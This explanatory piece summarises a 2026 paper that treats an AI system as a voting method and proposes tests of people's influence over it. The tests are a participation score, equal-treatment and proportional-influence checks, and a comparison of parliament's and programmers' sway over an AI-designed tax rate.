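Researchers have begun looking for ways to test how much control people have over an AI system. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats the system as a voting method that takes a task and everyone's stated preferences and produces a result. Researchers can then test whether the system has the properties that theorists expect of a good voting method.

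One such property is that nobody should be worse off for taking part. To test it, researchers would run the system with and without one person's preferences and check that she likes the result at least as well when the system takes them into account. They would repeat this for many people and tasks:

participation score = cases in which taking part did no harm / all cases tested

If 100 groups each tested a tax designer on 50 budgets, and taking part did no harm in 4,750 of the 5,000 cases, the score would be 95 percent.

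A high score doesn't prove people have any influence. A system that ignored everyone would score 100 percent, because the result would be the same whether or not they took part. Bachmann and colleagues notice a similar problem with a test of equal treatment, which a system can pass by ignoring everyone equally, so they suggest several other tests. Researchers can check whether everyone prefers the result the system would have produced without public input, in which case consulting people made things worse. Researchers can also check whether a group that makes up 20 percent of those affected influences at least 20 percent of decisions over time.

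Before an AI system runs, Bachmann and colleagues would let affected people help decide whether to use AI for the task at all, what the system should maximise, and what standards it must meet before anyone relies on it. They report no trials with real participants, so we don't know how an existing system would score.

A ministry could also compare parliament's influence over a tax with that of the programmers who built the simulator. Suppose parliament sets the inequality aversion and the programmers choose the assumed elasticity. If raising inequality aversion from 1 to 2 moved the AI's top rate by 3 points, and doubling the elasticity moved it by 16, the programmers would have had more say over the rate than parliament.
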